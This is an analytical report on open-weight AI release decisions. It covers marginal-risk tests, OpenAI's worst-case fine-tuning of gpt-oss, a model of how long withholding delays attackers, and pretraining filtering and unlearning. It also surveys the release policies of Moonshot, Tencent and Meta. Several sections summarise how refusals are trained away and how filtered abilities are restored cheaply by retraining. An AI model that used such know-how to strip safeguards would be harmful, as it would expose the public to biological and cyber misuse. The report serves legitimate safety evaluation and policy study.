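The proposal is hard to apply because the chapter on thresholds doesn't say how much lower the threshold should be for open-weight models, and it recommends a "holistic judgment" instead of separate tests for each consideration. Two developers with identical results could reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the advice. Developers also haven't agreed on a threshold for closed models, at least in biology, so even an agreed reduction wouldn't give them a common threshold for open ones.

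Developers could also count the same danger twice. Suppose a model scores 30 with its refusals intact and 50 with them removed, and the closed-model threshold is 60. A developer that compares 50 with 60 has already allowed for the loss of the refusals. If it also cuts the threshold to 45 because refusals are easy to remove, it counts that loss twice and withholds a model it might reasonably have published. Some reduction would still be justified, because nobody can monitor an open-weight model's users or withdraw the model, but it should be smaller than one that also covers the lost refusals.

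It is also hard to see how a society's resilience could set the threshold for weights that anyone in the world can download. A country with good cyber defences might withstand the release of a model that would do serious damage in a country with poor ones. The developer would have to plan for the least prepared place its model is likely to reach, so allowing for resilience would rarely raise the threshold much.

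It is unclear which open-weight developers would follow the advice, since they would have to hold back models while their competitors remained free to sell closed equivalents. Z.ai's co-authorship gives the proposal some influence in the industry, but the document is general guidance for developers and does not commit Z.ai to withholding anything.

Z.ai gives its own GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful release. Vetted security partners tried the model first, wider access and a hosted service followed, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The stages gave the partners time to study the model, which is useful when a model is good at finding flaws. Once the weights were out, though, simple methods were enough to get past the safeguards, leaving the public as exposed as an immediate release would have.

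## Comparing a new model with those already available

A dangerous model may have a small marginal risk if it adds little to what people can already get from other models and sources. A developer that judges releases by marginal risk may therefore publish a model it would have to withhold under a fixed limit.

### The argument for counting only the addition

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out this argument in detail in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They examined seven studies warning about misuse, from biological weapons to voice-cloning scams, and judged six of them too incomplete to show that open models increased the risk. For instance, if Wikipedia already describes a dangerous pathogen, showing that an open model can describe it too proves little.

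Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing a release: identify the threat and the attacker's resources, estimate the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, show what open models add, judge how easily defenders could adapt, and state the uncertainties. They tried this on two kinds of misuse. For automated searches for software flaws, they thought open models added little risk, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they thought the added risk was considerable, because people could adapt open image generators to depict particular individuals and there was no good defence. The cyber finding dates from early 2024, long before open models could build browser exploits, and they expected such answers to change as models improved.

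The answer also depends on what the developer compares the new model with. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers recommended comparing open models with closed ones or with older technologies. A new open model might add a lot compared with a search engine, but much less than it would compared with a closed model whose filters are easy to bypass.

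Suppose a developer has promised not to publish any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous ability, and its new model scores 55. It must withhold the weights. But if anyone can already download a model that scores 54, an attacker will use that one and lose almost nothing, while honest users miss whatever the new model does better. Nobody can withdraw the model that scores 54. The fact that a release can't be undone is the best reason for caution about the first dangerous open model, but it is also a reason to be more lenient about later ones.

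This reasoning holds if the existing model is as useful to an attacker as the new one. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer it as a complete rule for release decisions. They acknowledged that their framework gives no way to weigh benefits against risks, cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and does not make developers coordinate. Zhang also notes that marginal-risk comparisons need a shared baseline, which people often can't agree on.

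### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented use of the argument. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could train the larger model to the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. gpt-oss therefore had to stay below a fixed limit and also pass a marginal test.

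*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the worst-case fine-tuning test that answered these questions. Other developers had mostly measured how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor guide to the risk from a model that anyone can retrain. The OpenAI team instead simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

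OpenAI first trained the new model until it refused almost no harmful requests. The company then made a biology version, trained with a web browser and specialist material, and a cybersecurity version, trained on hacking puzzles. It compared these with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3, which it had already judged to be below its High capability level.

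| Test | Expert reference | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Level with all three |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | One point higher | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |
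| SecureBio's four exams, on average | Varies | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | Three points lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | None | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

The released model scored zero on the written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but the retrained version beat the expert reference. Its gains came partly from no longer refusing and partly from greater ability. The retrained version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the team had given it extra training for that task.

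The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused the test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker looking for flaws in published code might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network could not.

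On tacit knowledge, o3 scores slightly higher than the retrained gpt-oss in the model card but one point lower in Wallace and colleagues' tests. Their tests used a near-final version, while the model card covers the released one. The gap is too small to affect the conclusion.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological ability but would not substantially advance the frontier of open models. That fairly summarizes the mixed results. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss beat all three open models by more than chance could explain, but on the other tests at least one of them came close.

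The comparison probably overstated the lead of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models and so underestimated what attackers could do with them. However, test scores do not measure how easy a model is to run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that scores the same as its rivals can still bring the same ability to many more people if it is easier to run. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the things they did not measure.

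The baseline also changed while OpenAI was still testing, so gpt-oss looked like a smaller step than it would have a few weeks earlier. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that a retrained gpt-oss generally did better than that model. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and reported that they were advanced enough that gpt-oss was not a significant step.

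### What the reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it replaced an outdated virology test and added training material on laboratory protocols.

METR (2025), which made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account of the review in October. The review was narrow. OpenAI wanted only changes it could make in 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also did not cover better-resourced organisations, such as a biology start-up retraining the model heavily for legitimate purposes and then publishing the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It says it removed a reference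 to an earlier draft of OpenAI's study at the company's request, but did not change its conclusions.

METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test about errors in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of OpenAI's four original biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so the judgement that o3 was below High seemed to depend heavily on it. METR's review led OpenAI to fix a version of the test that had overestimated the models' performance. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed. o3 also fell short of the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench, which gave some independent support for the judgement.

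METR's main unresolved complaint was that OpenAI had never published what a model must score to count as High, or why. OpenAI first replied that it made such judgements through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threats and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, explain them or describe how it had registered them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 was itself below the High threshold.

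Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, accept that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but object that it rests on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. The second objection is a little unfair, because outside reviewers improved the tests, though none could have blocked the release. The first is harder to answer. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. Those models then became part of the baseline for everyone else. Transformer saw the same danger in DeepSeek's V3.2, which it thought would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners, on the grounds that releasing another dangerous model matters little if such models will exist anyway.

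### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability and the best closed model scores 60. Developers publish five open models in turn, each scoring 4 points more than the last, and they all regard a gain of less than 5 points as insignificant. Every release is allowed, and the open models reach 60. A single release that went from 40 to 60 would not have been allowed. If the developers had instead agreed never to publish a model scoring above 55, they would not have published the fourth model, which scores 56.

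The same sequence moves the lower boundary in DeepSeek's policy, under which a model is L1 if it is below the best open model, L2 if it is at or above that level but below the frontier, and L3 if it reaches the frontier:

| Release | Score | Tier when its developer assesses it | Scores that are L1 afterwards | Scores that are L2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | – | – | Below 40 | 40 to 59 |
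| First | 44 | L2 | Below 44 | 44 to 59 |
| Second | 48 | L2 | Below 48 | 48 to 59 |
| Third | 52 | L2 | Below 52 | 52 to 59 |
| Fourth | 56 | L2 | Below 56 | 56 to 59 |
| Fifth | 60 | L3 | Below 60 | None |

A model that scores 55 starts in L2, which requires a red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval. After the fourth release, the same model is just as dangerous but falls in L1, which requires neither, and by the end L2 no longer exists.

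DeepSeek's rule would still catch the fifth model because it reaches the frontier, but only if DeepSeek developed it. If a company without such a rule releases it, DeepSeek can then release anything below 60 as L1. The example also assumes that the frontier stays fixed, which favors the policy. If the best closed model improves by 4 points with each release, it reaches 80 by the end, and the model that scores 60 is in L2 instead of L3.

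Wallace and colleagues saw that their own method could miss a series of releases that together push the frontier to High or Critical, without any one of them being a clear jump. They therefore advise open-weight developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. They also thought even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

One reply is that developers need not measure marginal risk against the latest model. Kapoor and colleagues allow hypothetical baselines, so developers could fix theirs at a particular date. The five releases score 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 points higher than the original 40. A rule limiting the total increase to 12 points would stop the fourth release, even though it scores only 4 points more than the third.

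The developer of the fourth model can reasonably object that the first three are already released, so withholding its own would prevent only the last 4 points. A cumulative total of the open models' progress doesn't by itself show how much difference one company's decision makes.

That objection can undercount the company's contribution, though, because each release also reduces the measured increase from the next one. If the fourth developer withholds its model, the best open model stays at 52, and the fifth developer's model would add 8 points and fail the 5-point test. If the fifth developer therefore withholds its model too, the fourth developer's decision makes a difference of 8 points (60 instead of 52), not 4. If the fifth developer would publish anyway, open models reach 60 either way, and withholding the fourth model only delays part of the increase. A developer that takes marginal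 risk seriously should consider how its release would affect later ones, although it can only guess what its competitors would do.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model can also protect the public less than a score suggests, because some attackers will obtain a similar ability anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats withholding as a delay that protects the public only until dangerous people find a substitute. When a developer keeps its weights private, people who want the ability may develop their own, steal it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for another company to release a similar model.

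Commey distinguishes three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to find substitutes. Defenders are spread across many organisations, some small and poor. Opportunistic attackers take what is free and easy to use, and are unlikely to find a substitute.

His model gives each group a constant rate λ of finding a substitute, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of still having none after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. Release adds something only for people who would otherwise still be waiting. If the model is equally useful to everyone, Commey's baseline rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders give these results after one year:

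| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | Share of the model's full benefit that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

On these figures, withholding the model holds defenders back more than it does sophisticated attackers. This is true whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, and the reverse is true when defenders are faster. If the attackers' rate is 0.2 and the defenders' is 1.5, for example, release adds about 3.7 times as much to sophisticated attackers' capability as to defenders'. A faster rate for attackers does not by itself justify release, because the ability may be more useful for attack than for defence, and release helps opportunistic attackers most.

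In biology, this last group includes the novices whom Anthropic and OpenAI worried about in 2025. Withholding a model can keep a dangerous ability from them for a long time if no comparable open model exists. Once one does, novices can use it too, and withholding a second model delays hardly anyone. Withholding is therefore most useful when a developer's model would be the first of its kind, which is also when a marginal-risk test is most likely to support it.

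Withholding protects defenders if they use the time. Commey considers a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets it later. The window helps only if those defenders put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. For a window of τ years, with defenders deploying protections at a rate μ and sophisticated attackers finding substitutes at a rate λ, the probability is:

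μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months on average to deploy (μ = 2.5). A one-year window then succeeds about 70% of the time and a four-month window about half the time. If defenders need two years and attackers find a substitute in three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. Developers that offer early access should therefore tie the length of the window to patches installed rather than to a fixed period.

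When an attacker such as a state has already built or stolen an equivalent model, keeping a new model's weights private deprives defenders of a tool without hindering the attacker. Even then, Commey finds withholding justified if it prevents enough opportunistic misuse or rare catastrophic harm. In emergencies such as the Hugging Face break-in, a developer can also give vetted defenders a copy to run on their own machines without publishing the model.

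Commey ran the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions to see which policy came out best. Releasing weights with ordinary safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, permanent control by the developer in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Safeguards that experts can remove still helped in the model because they deterred casual misuse. Permanent control was best in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

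Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened the ranges, permanent control was the best policy in 32.3% of cases, almost as many as safeguarded release. His model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although a weaker AI model may be enough for some attacks. Nobody has yet measured how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute. AISI's lag of four to seven months comes from comparing the release dates of similar models, and an attacker might steal a model sooner or take much longer to make use of a published one.

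Commercial interests can also distort the decision to release a model. Commey argues that a company selling access may withhold more than is good for society, and that one gaining users from free weights may publish too much, because other people would suffer the harm from any misuse.

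## Removing dangerous abilities before release

A developer that takes a dangerous test result seriously can still publish a version of the model without the dangerous ability. The forecasts of a stop gave this option little weight, although Zuckerberg's test in 2024 was whether Meta could mitigate a bad behaviour, and Greenblatt wanted developers to remove virology from their training data. In the earlier example, each developer withheld its weights 73% of the time, and all six did so 15% of the time. If each published a reduced version in half of the cases where it would have withheld the model, those figures would fall to 36% and about 0.2%.

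### Filtering biology out of the training data

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

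A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need checking. The team dropped the other 8% from the main body of text without checking them further. Only in a short final phase of one version did it send flagged documents to a classifier, a small program that judged whether a document was really about the dangerous subject, to keep harmless science. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training did.

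The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics related to biological weapons. Many were easy to guess, since always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and wrote a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering barely lowered their scores on tests of general knowledge.

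The team then trained the models further on the missing subject. Protections that developers add to a finished model had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Further training on harmless text didn't weaken this resistance either, which matters because many users adapt open models for ordinary purposes.

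Filtering the training data did not stop a model from using the relevant passage when researchers included it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the passage could read it without the model. That is a good answer for a trained biologist, but a novice may need the model's explanation more than the passage itself.

The models were also much smaller than the ones that worry governments, and weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers say that several large developers have mentioned filtering their data, but none has said precisely what it removed or how well the filter worked.

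### How long the protection lasts

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to reverse the 2025 filter would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. The data may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless research material and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. The filter is therefore a much better barrier against an untrained individual than against a team of specialists that already has suitable data.

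Later experiments tested whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since one dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise harmless article. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and were slightly worse at general biology.

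The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging because the most capable models are the largest. Rathi and Radford could still train the filtered model to refuse medical questions, and it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same training. But it was poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily use this method to allow some medical topics and refuse others.

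Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences instead of text. These models are small and usually open, and someone could misuse them to help design a virus. The developers of two other biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left many viral sequences out of their training data as a precaution. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins.

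One test measured how closely a model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, so the filter removed nearly two-thirds of the improvement. For other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. The protection was uneven across virus families, though, and retroviruses were the only family for which the team could be confident that the largest model had become worse at this task.

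Further training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor and cost about $47 to $79. Restoring the smaller models cost far less. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model with 2.8 trillion weights, like Kimi K3, would cost about $44,000 to $74,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a government. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates to a model almost a thousand times larger, and from proteins to text.

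The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about how model size affects the retraining an attacker needs. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the difference may come from the design. Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount of original training, but Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the absolute amount of retraining, which determines an attacker's cost, could grow even as its share shrank.

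### Hardening a finished model

A developer can instead train a finished model on a set of dangerous examples and a set of harmless ones. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal signals when it processes dangerous material and to leave them unchanged otherwise. The model should then be unable to understand the dangerous subject even when given a passage about it, which would address the main weakness of filtering.

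A dangerous ability usually survives attempts to suppress or remove it from a trained model. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after further training on harmless text. Tse and colleagues say that unlearning, a family of methods meant to make a model forget a subject, tends to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Rathi and Radford found that restoring the missing ability took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method.

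Filtering and circuit breaking together worked better than either alone, but no combination withstood an attack aimed at the weaknesses of both. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology by training it on documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This often raised the model's scores on the dangerous topics. They suspect the false documents made it familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

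Hardening has the practical advantage that a developer can do it after a test has found a problem. Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to repeat much of an expensive training run. Filtering, the more durable protection, is therefore available mainly to developers that decided they needed it before they had any test result, whereas the forecasts assumed that the result would come first.

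A newer method tries to avoid this problem by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run would then produce two models, and the developer could reserve the complete one for trusted users.

### Why hacking is harder to take out

Filtering works best on facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it worked on biology but has been less reliable against toxic language, which doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Hacking also differs from biology. It needs some specialist facts, but much of it is reading code, working out why a program fails and persisting through a long series of steps, all of which a model learns from ordinary programming.

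In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, general weaknesses caused most of the model's failures at hacking. A developer that fixes those weaknesses for its programming customers will probably also make the model better at hacking, even without training it on any text about hacking.

Few customers would notice that a model had never read about enhancing viruses, but a filter broad enough to remove most hacking ability would probably also make the model worse at programming, one of the main things people pay AI companies for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether filtering can limit abilities as closely linked as offensive hacking and defensive security. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering errors and reduced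 data quality already make the method difficult at scale.

Developers have therefore removed only the most specialised material. For its Beam model, Reflection AI left out collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of how attackers operate, and it also trained the model to refuse. Irregular then tested Beam, and Reflection AI described Beam's hacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded". Without results for an unfiltered Beam, nobody can tell how much the filtering limited that ability.

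### What Moonshot and Tencent removed

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company had found hacking-related material in two later stages of training. These were mid-training, when developers feed a model carefully selected text, and reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept general programming.

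K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and a similar version without the reductions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the reductions doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still completed about nine tasks for every ten that the other version did. It also did better than Kimi K3.

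Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this limit depends on what existing models can already do, and the most capable of them could be closed.

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, announced its Hy4 model on 4 November. Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4* reports that it has 770 billion weights, up from 295 billion for Hy3. Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity training to defensive uses, such as finding flaws and helping to fix them. Tencent's specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping people break into software. Tencent also said that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

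Attackers also have to find flaws, so the training that Tencent kept helps them with that first step. The material it removed included reverse engineering, according to Reuters' shorter report of the same title. Hugging Face's investigators needed help with reverse engineering when closed models refused them. Filtering can therefore deprive defenders of help too, and the developer can't reverse it for a trusted user in an emergency, as it could with an overcautious refusal.

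No outside evaluator appears to have published a test of either model's hacking ability since the reductions. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* provides a baseline, reporting that the older Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench when the British and American institutes assessed it. Repeating that test on K3.1 Pro would show whether the new model is more dangerous than the old one, but not what the filter achieved, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. Evaluators would also need to test K3.1 Pro after further training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

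### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, such as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, the public gets the weights last. Tse and colleagues also suggest controlled downloads for approved users, though a single approved user could leak the files. Staging removes a dangerous ability only if the developer changes the model in response to what early testers find.

The benefit of a staged release depends heavily on how long the stages last. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, less than three weeks later. Even if only defenders had been able to use the model in that time, under Commey's baseline rates they would have had about a 13% chance of putting protections in place before sophisticated attackers found a substitute and before the public release.

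Tencent planned to publish Hy4's weights after the launch, along with a report on the model's safety tests. If the two come out together, outsiders can't object to the report before people have downloaded the model. Tencent had already published the weights of an early version, *Hy4 Preview*. If it trained that version without Hy4's limits, attackers can keep using it.

### A substitute for a stop, or a postponement

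Petropoulos and colleagues accept critics' findings that unlearning and resistant training either damage useful abilities or are easy to get round, but they think it is far too early to dismiss these methods. They want more investment in them, along with better defences in society, such as stricter screening of DNA orders, and release conditions that tighten as models become more capable. On this view a general stop would be unnecessary, because it would withhold whole models from everyone to keep a few people from using a small part of them. The biology results give this view some support, since filtering removed much specialist knowledge with few side effects, and the novices who most worried Anthropic and OpenAI are the least able to restore it.

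The other reading is that removal only postpones the decision. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data. Models are also getting better at using documents they are given. K3.1 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, so a user could supply a large amount of the material that the filter removed.

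Judging by Moonshot's figures, filtering may postpone dangerous hacking abilities only briefly. K3.1 Pro with its reductions still outscored Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published in July. The filter therefore lowered the score on that benchmark by less than about three months of progress had raised it. If this continues, a filtered model would reach any fixed level of danger at most about three months later than an unfiltered one, and Moonshot would again have to decide whether to withhold the weights.

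## Release decisions in the United States and Europe

Meta has changed its release policy more often than any other large Western developer. It published its most capable models, then kept one private, then returned to publishing models a step below its most capable. Its record is the best Western evidence on whether a dangerous test result can make an open-weight developer withhold a model, and for how long.

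### Meta's open models, 2024 and 2025

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, it reported two uplift trials in its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. In one, teams of two had six hours to plan an imaginary chemical or biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a Llama model as well. In the other, 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half of them experienced hackers, attacked one simulated target using the internet and then a similar one with the model's help. Meta found no significant uplift in either trial. Practice on the first target should have made the model look more useful than it was in the hacking trial, so the lack of uplift there is more convincing, though trials of this size can easily miss a modest effect.

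So Meta had evidence in favour of publishing and little to lose by it. In a letter accompanying the release, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not make its money by selling access to models.

In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, with about two trillion weights. Meta never released Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's engineers were struggling to make it enough of an improvement on earlier models. The reported problem was quality, so Behemoth does not support the forecast that dangerous abilities would stop releases.

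Zuckerberg first cited safety as a reason to withhold models in a letter of 30 July 2025 about "personal superintelligence". He wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that some models had become too big for most outsiders to run, and that publishing those might mainly help Meta's competitors. Meta had barely begun the overhaul that produced its next models, so neither reason can have come from testing them.

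### Muse Spark and the biological finding

Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI to run the overhaul, and Wang released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the model was proprietary but Zuckerberg promised new open models in the same family.

Wang later gave Bloomberg a safety reason, saying that Spark "triggered some high risk areas" during early training, particularly in biology. According to Telecomlive's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*, Meta kept the model closed because it couldn't safely contain those risks in an open release, and Wang said rival developers were running into the same problem.

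Meta's safety reports largely support his claim. The company tested its models with and without their safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version in which several AI agents work on a question together. Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from this version without safeguards. It rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with safeguards in place and access limited to Meta's own chat service. By 9 July, Meta (2026) also could not rule out high cybersecurity risk from Muse Spark 1.1.

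To reduce Spark's risk to the level at which Meta's framework permits release, the company filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added guardrails to the system around it. A download doesn't include those guardrails, so a hosted Spark could meet the framework's requirements even if a downloadable version didn't.

This is close to what the forecasters described, since a test result triggered a written rule and the developer did not release the weights. As with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, the rule applied because testing could not rule out danger.

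### Meta's return to open weights

Meta published weights again on 10 August 2026, releasing Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence. The model has 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a distilled version of the larger Muse models, which means Meta trained it to imitate them. Meta rates Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, so the rule that had applied to Spark did not apply to it.

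Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay the same day. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that he criticised American restrictions for benefiting foreign laboratories. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he also promised an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. He said that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases met them. On paper, this is a change from the 2025 framework, which left these decisions to senior managers.

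Critics thought Zuckerberg had not reckoned with the dangers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies. Zuckerberg's answer to such dangers is that safety comes from checks and balances. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* describes an interview in which he argued that if one AI can break into systems, everyone should have an AI to strengthen theirs. He objected there to companies that train advanced models and offer them to nobody, but added that Meta doesn't open everything either.

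Meta released the promised model on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had extra safety training because people would use it without Meta's guardrails, and that it met the framework's thresholds for release. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. Meta put detailed results in the model card but promised the full report for later, after people could already download the weights. It had also renamed its framework since July, and the thresholds it applied to Spark Open may not be the ones that were in doubt for Spark 1.1.

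It is also unclear how well the protections would survive an attempt to remove them. Developers filter data before training, so the filter's effect presumably remains when evaluators switch off a finished model's safeguards. If Meta tested Spark 1.1 that way, its doubts in July already took filtering into account. In that case, somebody who trained the refusals out of Spark Open would have a model in roughly the state that worried Meta three months earlier. The release included tools for further training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). This is normal, since customising is the main purpose of open weights, but it makes a worst-case fine-tuning test essential. Meta's announcement mentions no such test.

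The extra safety training seems to have reduced the model's ability very little. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that many observers suspected the training had broken the model, because Spark Open came out after Muse Spark 1.3 but was weaker. He thinks it much more likely that Spark Open is version 1.2, with a loss of about one point on a general index of ability. A loss that small is more likely if Meta mostly taught the model to refuse than if it removed a large body of knowledge.

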